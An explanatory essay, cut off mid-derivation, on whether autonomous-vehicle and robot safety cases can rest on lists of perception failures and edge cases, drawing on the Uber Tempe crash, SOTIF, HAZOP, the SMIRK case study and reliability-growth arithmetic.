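# Can the safety of autonomous vehicles and robots be assured by listing perception failures and edge cases?

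## What a safety case is, and what it means to rest one on a list of failures

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while it is active. The robotaxi company Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Before a driverless vehicle goes into service, or a robot starts work among people, its developer has to show that it is safe enough. Developers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

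One natural way to argue that a system is safe is to start from its perception failures, which are errors in the machine's picture of its surroundings. The machine may miss a pedestrian, detect an obstacle that isn't there, mistake a bicycle for a car or place a truck in the wrong lane. In the enumeration argument, a developer collects such failures and the situations that trigger them, deals with each one, and offers the finished list as grounds for calling the system safe.

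### From sensor to brake

Designs differ, but the driving task divides roughly into five steps. Sensors gather raw measurements. Perception uses them to identify objects and estimate each one's type, position and speed. Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path and a speed for the vehicle, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

The investigation of a fatal crash produced an unusually detailed record of how these steps were applied to one person. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the sequence from the vehicle's data. The software is long obsolete, but the steps are still recognisable.

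The vehicle carried one lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), eight radars and eleven cameras. The perception software combined their data, tracked each object and classed it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The prediction software then gave the object a goal typical of its class and used that goal and the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it normally expected a "vehicle" in a traffic lane to continue along the lane. Two design rules turned out to matter. The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever its class changed, and it gave no goal to an object classed as "other", so it treated that object as standing still.

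| Seconds before impact | Perception | Prediction | Planning and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (first detection, by radar) | None; outside the car's path | No response to her |
| 5.2 | Other | Static | No response |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane | No response |
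| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan fails; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Hold ends; alert sounds; plan for a gradual slowdown |

Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would trigger violent manoeuvres. It had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared. If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the system would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. The human operator was supposed to intervene in such cases, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman. The sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before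 impact, but the perception system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Learned models have since made the steps less distinct, but have not eliminated them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one network fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and learned numerical summaries, another predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, and a separate onboard layer checks each trajectory. Other companies rely more on a single "end-to-end" model that goes from sensor data to driving. A vice president at Waymo, which competes with these companies, told Axios that this approach introduces risks (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, though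 Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the difference between the two companies' systems.

To list a missed pedestrian as a perception failure, an engineer needs an intermediate output in which the pedestrian should have appeared. If the model exposes no such output, the engineer can inspect only the driving.

### Faults, failures, hazards and harm

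The Uber vehicle's ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the Tempe trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defect. A component fault is a part that no longer works as built, such as a dead camera or a crashed computer. The Tempe crash involved a perception failure without a component fault, because the parts worked as designed but the system still represented the road incorrectly. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is the branch of safety engineering that deals with this kind of danger.

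A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is the injury or damage itself. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), which sets out Waymo's approach, describes a causal chain from hazard to harm. A triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the system, and the weakness produces hazardous behaviour, such as pulling out in front of a cyclist. Harm follows only if somebody is there to be hurt and nobody regains control in time. If the cyclist brakes soon enough to avoid a collision, the hazard causes no harm.

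A raw count of detection errors is a poor guide to danger because many perception failures don't affect safety. A false alarm in a neighbouring lane, for example, may cause no reaction. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts an error as safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) notes that failing to detect a vehicle may be hazardous when it is close but benign when it is far away.

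Harm can also occur when perception works. On 23 January 2026, near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. The child had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using a model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

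If that account is right, the crash adds nothing to a list of perception failures. The national road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles around. Waymo's comparison seems to take the car's approach speed as given, so it does not show whether a careful driver would already have been going slower.

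The Tempe crash falls between these cases, because how much the misclassification mattered depended on what happened after perception. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo, the car's maker, later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake as hard as the system allows even when a collision is unavoidable. Both changes make a failure to recognise a pedestrian less dangerous, though neither by itself enables the system to recognise one.

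### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from one broad claim and divides it into narrower ones until each narrow claim rests directly on evidence. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) lists the three elements as requirements, arguments and evidence. In an example that Salay and colleagues cite, the claim that a vehicle will stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is crossing rests partly on the claim that perception places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position. Test results can support the narrower claim, but engineers also have to argue that 50 centimetres is good enough and that the test images resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive. They often diagram the whole structure in a standard notation called Goal Structuring Notation.

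The argument in a safety case is easy to neglect, and adding more test reports does not supply one. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) object to putting the safety case together at the end of development from whatever documents exist by then, a practice they have found widespread in the car industry.

The top claim in a safety case is usually "absence of unreasonable risk". The road-vehicle standards that Favarò and colleagues quote define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context according to society's moral concepts. The claim concerns residual risk, the risk that remains after the developer has treated the known hazards, so people may still get hurt even if the claim is true. The United Nations and European Union rules examined in *A Review of Conceptualizations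 of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) use the same notion, with human driving as the baseline.

### What counts as an edge case

Developers talk more about edge cases than about perception failures, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. In general engineering, an edge case is one parameter at an extreme value, such as exceptionally low visibility. A "corner case" is a combination of conditions that are unremarkable individually, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and a car braking suddenly. In driving, "edge case" more often means a rare event. The definition in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) includes any novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention.

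In machine learning, an edge case can also mean something under-represented in the training data. Koopman argues for this sense in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, drawing on about 30 years of work on self-driving safety. His team found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Yellow raincoats are common, so an edge case in this sense need not be rare on the road. It can also be an unfamiliar combination of familiar things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole involve the same elements but call for different driving. The vehicle should stop for the pedestrian, wait and then go, but it should stay stopped for the worker until the sign is turned. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated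 Driving Corner Cases* (2025) formalises a related distinction between new objects in an otherwise familiar scene and familiar content under a shift in the whole image.

The training-data sense suits a discussion of safety best, because how well a machine handles a situation depends on its preparation, not on how often people meet that situation. Here, an edge case is any situation, common or rare, for which the system was inadequately trained or designed. The Tempe crossing was an edge case in this sense, even though people cross roads between crosswalks every day and Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times.

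Koopman holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake an ADS makes is by definition an edge case. This definition makes the label easy to apply after an incident but much harder to apply before one. It also ties the list of edge cases to one version of one system, because retraining the model removes some entries and may add others.

### The premises of the enumeration argument

Salay and colleagues give the enumeration argument a mathematical form. They want to bound the probability that misperception by one component leads to a crash, and they divide it among "hazardous misperception patterns". Each pattern pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of perception errors that would cause a dangerous move in it. In their example a vehicle is waiting to turn left, misses an oncoming car or misjudges its speed over several camera frames, and turns. If the patterns do not overlap, the bounds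 add up:

$$\gamma_C \geq \gamma_{res} + \sum_i \gamma_i$$

Here γ<sub>C</sub> is the bound for the component as a whole, γ<sub>i</sub> the bound for pattern *i*, and γ<sub>res</sub> the bound for crashes caused by misperceptions that no listed pattern covers. Each γ<sub>i</sub> is the product of how often the scenario occurs, how often the errors occur within it, and how often they then end in a crash. Suppose a vehicle turns left across traffic once every 10 kilometres, makes the relevant errors in one turn in a million, and crashes in half of those. That pattern would contribute one crash per 20 million kilometres. Engineers can estimate all three factors by testing and simulation. The residual term is different because it covers failures that nobody has described.

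Waymo does not approve releases on this reasoning alone. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria for approving a release and write that no single method covers everything. But the enumeration argument is common, as part or all of a safety case, so the five premises it needs are worth stating in full.

1. The developer can find the failures that matter. In their 2023 paper Favarò and colleagues openly list a version of this among their assumptions, that a "sufficiently exhaustive list of hazards" is possible. The evidence that bears on it is the coverage of the hazard analysis and the rate at which new high-severity scenarios still turn up.

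2. The developer can fix each failure or make it harmless. Relevant evidence includes tests against explicit requirements, and simulations in which engineers inject perception errors into a scenario and count the crashes. A lower speed, a second type of sensor or an independent check on trajectories may make a failure harmless without curing it.

3. The fixes hold and do not create new failures. This calls for comparison between successive releases, on old scenarios as well as the repaired one. Learned models make the comparison necessary, because retraining can alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch, and it may also leave the original problem in place.

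4. The failures that the developer missed carry little risk, taken together. Salay and colleagues suggest one possible source of evidence, a catalogue of pre-crash scenarios that accounts for 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes in the United States. The remaining 0.6 percent could serve as a basis for γ<sub>res</sub>, on the assumption that records of human crashes carry over to machines. Crash rates from vehicles in service bear on this premise too. So does the shape of the distribution of rare events, which may have a heavy tail: very many events, each improbable, that together make up a large share of the total.

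5. The world and the software stay close enough to the ones that the developer analysed. Public roads are what Loba and colleagues call an open context, an environment that nobody can fully specify at design time because it is complex, unpredictable and changing. The evidence here has to come from monitoring after deployment, and from a record of what changed with each software release and each new city.

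## How perception failures and edge cases are found and listed

### The SOTIF process

ISO 21448, the international standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), gives developers a procedure for listing dangerous situations and working through them. It was published in 2022, after a preliminary version in 2019. It covers hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. These can be in the specification, as when Uber's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, or in performance, as when a camera cannot see against the sun.

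The procedure applies within the operational design domain (ODD), the declared conditions in which a system is meant to operate, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. The standard divides the scenarios in that domain into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025, *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*).

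| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2: change the system, then verify the change by testing |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3: search for these scenarios |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) summarises the process as a loop. Engineers specify the function, identify its risks and ask what harm each could do. If a risk is not acceptable, they look for its triggering conditions. If the system responds badly to those conditions, they modify it and update the requirements. They then verify, by testing, that the modified system handles the known hazardous scenarios. Next, they validate it by searching for hazardous scenarios that nobody has listed. They add any they find to the known scenarios and repeat the loop. They stop when they estimate that the chance of meeting an unlisted hazardous scenario is small enough.

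Before anyone can verify a row on the list, somebody has to define a pass. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague for this, as Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out. Engineers must say what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much cover the system should detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row are tolerable. A complete specification of the right output for every input is out of reach in all but trivial applications, so Burton replaces it with a condition on probabilities:

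$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,A(i)\,\wedge\,G(i)} P(i)}{\sum_{i:\,A(i)} P(i)} \geq AC$$

Here *P(i)* is the probability of meeting input *i* on the road. *A(i)* holds if the input satisfies the assumptions about the operating environment, and *G(i)* holds if the system's output for it is good enough. Among the inputs the system is meant to handle, the share it handles well must reach the acceptance criterion *AC*. Nobody knows *P* exactly for public roads, so testers usually count every test input equally. A test set full of easy daytime images will then produce a misleadingly high pass rate.

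### Prompting experts with guidewords

ISO 21448 does not specify where the entries on the list should come from. One source is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. Analysts divide a system into parts, name the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guidewords such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what consequences it would have.

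In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied this method to computer vision in general. They followed information from the light source through the air to the objects in the scene, then through the camera's optics and electronics to the algorithm. They divided this path into seven "locations" with 52 parameters in total. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guidewords gave 884 combinations, and at least three authors worked through each location. The exercise took a year and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because some had several meanings. A few entries, slightly simplified, follow.

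| Location and parameter | Guideword | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure time is shorter than expected | Detail disappears through underexposure |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | The algorithm finds nothing to match between images |
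| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |

The team then used the list to audit existing test data for stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points between two camera images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to that task and looked for them in three widely used datasets. They found 34 in one version of the Middlebury indoor dataset, 57 in a later version, and 76, or about a quarter of the relevant entries, in KITTI, a set of street scenes. Most of the entries they found involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or one object hiding another. All three datasets lacked many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium between object and camera, and of the sensor, so an algorithm could score well on them without being tested under those conditions.

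To test whether the listed hazards mattered, Zendel and colleagues marked the hazardous areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms on them. The error rate in the marked areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for whole images, depending on the algorithm and dataset. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave about the same results as whole images, so the hazards themselves probably caused the extra errors. The KITTI results were erratic because the laser scanner that supplied the correct distances had trouble with many of the same hazards as the cameras, including reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017) extended the work to five datasets and nine algorithms, and again found that images containing listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones.

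These experiments support the entries on the list, but they cannot show how many are missing. A HAZOP also depends heavily on the people who carry it out. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) notes that considering too many deviations leads to combinatorial explosion, and that the whole analysis depends on which parameters the analysts choose. Another difficulty is that a generic list treats a learned perception algorithm much like any other component. Molloy (2022) therefore proposes guidewords for machine-learned perception that cover the ways a trained model can fail as well as the effects of the environment, and illustrates them with a partial analysis of a road vehicle.

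### Starting from the physics of the sensors

Another way to build the list is to ask how each sensor can physically fail. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0* (2026) notes that combinations of weather and traffic are effectively infinite, so nobody can classify them all. But a vehicle perceives them through visible light (cameras), radio waves (radar) and infrared light (lidar), and each of these channels can degrade in only a limited number of ways. For an automated vehicle, "rain" means weaker sensor signals, false returns from raindrops and less grip on the road. The association holds that engineers who work from such physical principles can produce a finite and systematically comprehensive set of scenarios.

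In the framework, a perception disturbance is anything that prevents the sensors from perceiving the surroundings correctly. Some disturbances originate in the vehicle itself, such as a badly mounted sensor, a heavy load that tilts the car and its sensors, or a bicycle rack that blocks the view. Others come from outside, including dirt, fogging, difficult light and obstructed views. The framework includes models of the mechanisms involved for each type of sensor. The camera models cover hidden objects, loss of contrast, and saturation, in which part of the image receives so much light that it loses all detail.

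The international standard ISO 34502 has the same structure. According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), it combines disturbances in perception, traffic and vehicle control, which correspond to the stages of perceiving, planning and controlling. For ordinary vehicles on highways, the traffic part consists of 24 basic scenarios, which engineers can combine into more complex ones.

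In a list organised by physical cause, unlike a collection of incidents, a single entry covers a whole class of failures. An entry for camera saturation applies to glare from the setting sun, oncoming headlights or a wet road, whatever object the glare hides. Testers need entries this broad because they cannot test every possible image. Zendel and colleagues calculate that even a greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10<sup>739,811</sup> forms, so the only practical approach is to divide images into classes and test representatives of each. Entries based on physical causes also stay valid longer than most, because retraining a model may change which pedestrians it misses but does not change the brightness at which the camera saturates.

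The claim to completeness is limited, however, because the association evaluates only events that are both reasonably foreseeable and preventable. It leaves the rest to mitigation, later learning or insurance. The physics also does little to predict how a trained network will respond to a clear signal. In Koopman's example, the perception system that had trouble with bright yellow clothing could miss a person even in a perfectly exposed image. Models of light or radio waves can't predict that failure because its cause lies in the training data.

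### Taxonomies, fleet data and automatic generation

Taxonomies of corner cases help a team find gaps in its list by sorting unusual situations according to what is unusual about them. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* distinguishes new objects, such as an unfamiliar raincoat, from shifts in the whole image, such as low sun. A team whose list contains only weather and lighting can then see that it has neglected objects, though it can't learn from the taxonomy which objects to add.

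Driving data can suggest perception failures and edge cases to list. Projects such as PEGASUS in Germany have built scenario databases by sorting recorded traffic and accidents into categories. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association sees two weaknesses in this approach: coverage depends on how much data has accumulated, and public datasets consist mostly of images and trajectories, which often lack information on why perception failed. A developer's own fleet can record more detailed sensor data to help explain failures, but coverage still depends on the amount of data. The association prefers to use traffic data to check a theoretically derived list for gaps, and to estimate how often the listed scenarios occur and over what range of speeds and distances.

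Developers can also use software to search for failures. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, built a system that does this on a single laptop. It tests a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room in the right order without hitting obstacles, which the robot senses with a seven-beam lidar. One language model writes layouts for the room and revises them using criticism from another. A simulator then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, collides more than 24 times, or reaches less than three quarters of the tiles on average, the system prompts for variations on that layout. Otherwise it prompts for something different from the recent layouts.

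The researchers compared 512 layouts from this system with 512 from each of two random generators. The robot completed fewer runs in the language models' layouts and collided more often. The worst of them had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, and the robot collided 89 times and ran out of time in 15 of the 50 runs. A closely related layout produced 144 collisions. From the layouts' written descriptions, Hodge and colleagues identified "dense clusters of obstacles near the robot's starting point" as a triggering condition, and so moved it from the unknown hazardous scenarios to the known ones. A second condition was a blocked tile that forced the robot to reverse, although it had no rear-facing lidar.

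It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the language models choosing better layouts. They usually specified the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random generators drew from a range. A random generator set to the maximum might have found many of the same failures by crowding the room. The language models also covered less of the space of possible layouts than the random generators, so the researchers recommend using both. Their system has no absolute measure of coverage, and all its obstacles are stationary. The results show that automatic search can add useful entries to a list of failures for a simple robot, but a street full of moving people is a much larger space to search.

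### One row, worked through

Suppose a vehicle approaches a crossing shortly after a rain shower. The sun is low and directly ahead, and a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat steps out in front of the vehicle. Each of the methods above supplies part of the list entry for this situation.

The analysis of camera physics shows that the sun can affect the image in two opposite ways. The bright area may saturate and hide the pedestrian's outline, or the camera may shorten its exposure to compensate for the glare and leave the pedestrian as a dark shape. CV-HAZOP has entries for both overexposure and underexposure. The raincoat comes from Koopman's experience with a real system. Burton traces insufficiencies in a model back to limits in its training data or design, and those limits belong in the row as causes. A finished row might look like this.

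| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Low sun behind a pedestrian in yellow rainwear, wet road |
| Cause | The camera cannot capture such a wide range of brightness; the training data contain few people in yellow rainwear |
| Effect | Perception misses the pedestrian or detects them late |
| Hazard | The vehicle does not brake for a person in its path |
| Measure | Add training images; use radar or lidar to confirm obstacles; slow down when the camera detects glare |
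| Test | Vary the sun's height and direction, the clothing and the pedestrian's distance; check detection and braking |

The row lists two possible causes, which engineers can separate by testing yellow and ordinary clothing under both a low and a high sun. If the system misses yellow clothing under both suns, it probably needs better training data. If it misses everybody under a low sun, more pictures of raincoats will not help much. A better remedy is a camera with a wider brightness range or a second type of sensor, such as radar, which glare does not affect. If the system fails only on yellow clothing under a low sun, it would have passed separate tests of clothing and lighting, and the list would have shown both problems as solved while the dangerous combination remained.

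Engineers also have to turn the row into numbers. A functional scenario describes the situation in words, a logical scenario gives ranges for its parameters, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each. "Low sun" might become a range of 0 to 15 degrees above the horizon, from which testers pick individual values. If the sensor still performs poorly at 20 degrees, that range is too narrow, and the hazard will remain even though every test may pass.

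### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can inspect

Developers rarely publish their lists or the evidence behind them. One exception is SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, which Borg and colleagues built in a simulator. They released the software, the data and the complete safety case for its learned component. They followed the SOTIF process and AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning.

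The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane rural road with clear markings and green fields on both sides. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. It is always a clear day with the sun overhead. SMIRK's list would omit the row about low sun because the ODD excludes that condition.

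The hazard workshop identified only two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. The team rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, but judged that the driver could usually still brake. With ghost braking, the driver has almost no chance to intervene. The system therefore brakes only after a detection passes several checks. When the radar detects something less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network examines the camera image for a pedestrian. A second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically implausible detections.

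The team turned the two hazards into measurable requirements, several of which apply within 80 metres. That distance fits the four-second limit, since a car at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in that time.

- The component identifies pedestrians with an accuracy of 93 percent within 80 metres.
- It misses no more than 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- False detections per image stay at or below 0.1 percent.
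- In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian in no more than one of the five.
- It places each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position.

The requirement on sequences matters because errors tend to occur in consecutive images. Whatever makes the system miss a pedestrian in one image, such as an unusual coat, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Two misses in a row are therefore more common than the one in about 200 pairs of images that would be expected if each image had an independent 7 percent chance of failure.

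For training and testing, the team simulated eight human figures in 616 situations each, 4,928 in all, varying the walking speed, direction and distance. They added 100 situations with spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. The network trained on two men and a woman, while the final verification used a different woman, a child and a construction worker, so a good result could not come from memorising particular people.

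Borg and colleagues report that they validated the 93 percent threshold for SMIRK in a feasibility study and again in system testing. They claim that the evidence for the learned component is sufficient within its operational design domain (ODD). The safety case still needed 34 separate documents and other pieces of evidence, though it covered only one component on an almost empty road.

SMIRK also has acknowledged limits. It must never run in a real vehicle, and it is not designed to detect people who are sitting or lying on the road. All the children in the simulator were boys, and all the road workers were men. Using synthetic data particularly weakened the examples of things that are not pedestrians, because a cone in a simulated field poorly represents the clutter of a real roadside.

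Burton's point about probabilities applies here too. In 560 of the 616 situations, the pedestrian crosses the road, and in the other 56 they walk along it. If most people on a real country road walk along it, an average over the whole grid could hide poor performance in the situation drivers meet most often. SMIRK must also perform correctly in every situation within its ODD, which no finite set of tests can confirm, even in a world with one pedestrian and no bad weather.

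### When there is no perception output to check

Almost all of SMIRK's requirements refer to a pedestrian's position in an image, an intermediate result that an end-to-end model may not expose. End-to-end models also make it harder to list failures with a HAZOP. According to *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), a HAZOP needs a system divided into functional elements and an intended design from which those elements can deviate. An end-to-end model may have only one element. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, add that a learned model has no adequate design specification, because it acquires its behaviour from data and may learn something other than what its designers wanted. Analysts can still apply guide words such as "no" and "late" to braking, but the resulting list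 of driving errors doesn't show which ones began as perception errors.

Engineers can try to examine what a network has learned. Mohseni and colleagues cite a case in which a visualisation method showed that a network trained to steer a car had learned to respond to lane markings, road edges and parked vehicles. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has shown that such methods reveal everything a network relies on, and in practice designers use them more to improve models than to support a safety assessment.

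Engineers can still reproduce a condition such as low sun, degrade the camera image step by step, and record whether the vehicle brakes. But they can't easily tell how the condition led to a failure. If the vehicle doesn't stop for a pedestrian, the model may have missed the pedestrian, or detected them and predicted that they would wait. These causes need different remedies, and without knowing which applies, engineers cannot easily tell what other situations the same weakness affects. *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports that end-to-end systems become unsafe in unpredictable ways when bad weather, image distortions or sensor failures impair perception. It also finds that existing assessment methods do not capture how the degradation spreads through the model to its driving decisions.

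Some learned systems partly avoid this problem by keeping an intermediate picture of the world. Waymo's design, for example, still outputs objects that engineers can compare with the real street. A developer could also train an end-to-end model to report the objects it detects alongside its driving commands. Engineers could then fill in the missing columns of the list, but only if the driving commands depend on the reported objects. Unless the design enforces that dependence, a model could correctly mark the pedestrian in the yellow raincoat and still fail to brake.

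## How much risk can remain outside the list

A finished row, like the one about low sun and yellow rainwear, deals with one danger. The enumeration argument holds only if the dangers without a row also pose little risk in total. We can't inspect failures that nobody has found, but we can use simple arithmetic to show how much risk they could pose. That risk depends on how many types of failure there are and how often each one occurs.

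### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose failure type *i* occurs at random, on average *r<sub>i</sub>* times per mile, and engineers fix each type for good the first time a vehicle meets it. The probability that a type stays hidden for *T* miles is then e<sup>−r<sub>i</sub>T</sup>. Only hidden types can cause later failures, so the expected failure rate after *T* miles is

$$R(T)=\sum_i r_i\,e^{-r_iT}$$

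Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, derive the same sum for faults in ordinary software.

Now take two systems that each fail once per 1,000 miles at the start, and drive each of them ten million miles.

| | Thousand-type system | Million-type system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failure types | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rate of each type | One per million miles | One per billion miles |
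| Chance that a given type is still hidden | 0.005 percent | 99 percent |
| Types found and fixed | Almost certainly all | About 9,950 |
| Expected failure rate afterwards | One per 22 million miles | One per 1,010 miles |

The engineers on the million-type system have listed and repaired ten times as many failure types, yet their vehicle fails only about 1 percent less often than before. Halving its failure rate would take 693 million miles of driving. Driving 200 million miles, roughly the driverless distance Waymo reports, would reduce it by only 18 percent.

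Koopman calls this problem the heavy tail ceiling. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a NASA workshop presentation, illustrates it with a vehicle that meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles and then completes a billion miles of testing. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, testers see each kind about ten times and with luck fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, testers see only 1 percent of them, and fixing those increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The argument depends on the real world having a heavy tail distribution, and Koopman put a question mark after that phrase on his slide.

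A real system would probably have both common and rare failure types, so a team that extrapolated from early progress could badly underestimate the remaining risk. Suppose half of the starting failure rate comes from 500 types that each occur once per million miles, and the other half from 500,000 types that each occur once per billion. After three million miles, the failure rate has fallen to 52 percent of its starting value, but after ten million it is still at 50 percent.

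A NASA paper, *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, reports that most data on products under test have this general shape, in which the failure rate falls briefly and then stays low and constant for a long period. It attributes the high early rate to infant mortality, meaning defects that show up soon after use begins. The shape alone doesn't prove that a tail of rare design failures causes the constant part, because parts that break at random would produce it too.

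*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) applies the argument to the SOTIF search for unknown hazardous scenarios. If the events that trigger failures have a heavy tail, finding enough of them may cost more than any developer can afford, even when the evidence about known hazards looks good. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's short summary of his position, concludes that test driving and fixing each failure as it appears might never produce an acceptably safe vehicle.

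### A worst case based on the number of types

Bishop and Bloomfield also show how bad the remaining failure rate can be when nobody knows the individual rates. The term *r*e<sup>−rT</sup> is largest when *r* equals 1/*T*. After ten million miles, the hidden type that adds most to the expected failure rate is therefore one that occurs about once in ten million miles. Engineers have probably found anything much more common, and anything much rarer seldom happens. Even at this worst point a type contributes at most 1/(e*T*), so *N* types together contribute at most

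$$R(T)\le \frac{N}{eT}$$

For the thousand-type system after ten million miles of testing, the bound is one failure per 27,000 miles, which is very pessimistic but still better than the rate before testing. For the million-type system, the bound is one failure per 27 miles, which is worse than the rate before testing. The bound is not useful for that system until about 370 million miles of testing.

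The bound also requires an estimate of *N*. Software engineers can estimate it from the length of a program, because longer programs tend to contain more faults. The length of a perception program is much less useful for estimating how many street scenes will cause it to make errors.

A more encouraging possibility lies between the two systems in the table. Suppose every tenfold range of rates contains the same number of types, so that there are as many between one per million and one per ten million miles as between one per ten million and one per 100 million. The remaining failure rate then keeps falling, but each tenfold reduction takes ten times as many total miles. With 23 types in each tenfold range, the rate would be about one failure per million miles after ten million miles of driving, and one per ten million after 100 million.

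Bishop and Bloomfield compared their bound with records from several software systems. In telephone-switching equipment, the average time between failures was sometimes more than ten times as long as the bound required. But this time fell again after long use, apparently because new installations had configurations or patterns of use that activated new faults. The same could happen when a driverless fleet expands into a new city, since failure rates measured in the old city no longer apply.

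### Estimating what nobody has seen

The Good–Turing method estimates the combined rate of all unseen types, even when nobody knows how many there are. It divides the number of types that have occurred exactly once by the miles driven.

The method works because of a convenient piece of algebra. The probability that a vehicle meets type *i* exactly once in *T* miles is *r<sub>i</sub>T*e<sup>−r<sub>i</sub>T</sup>. If *f*<sub>1</sub> is the number of types seen exactly once, its expected value is the sum of these probabilities, so

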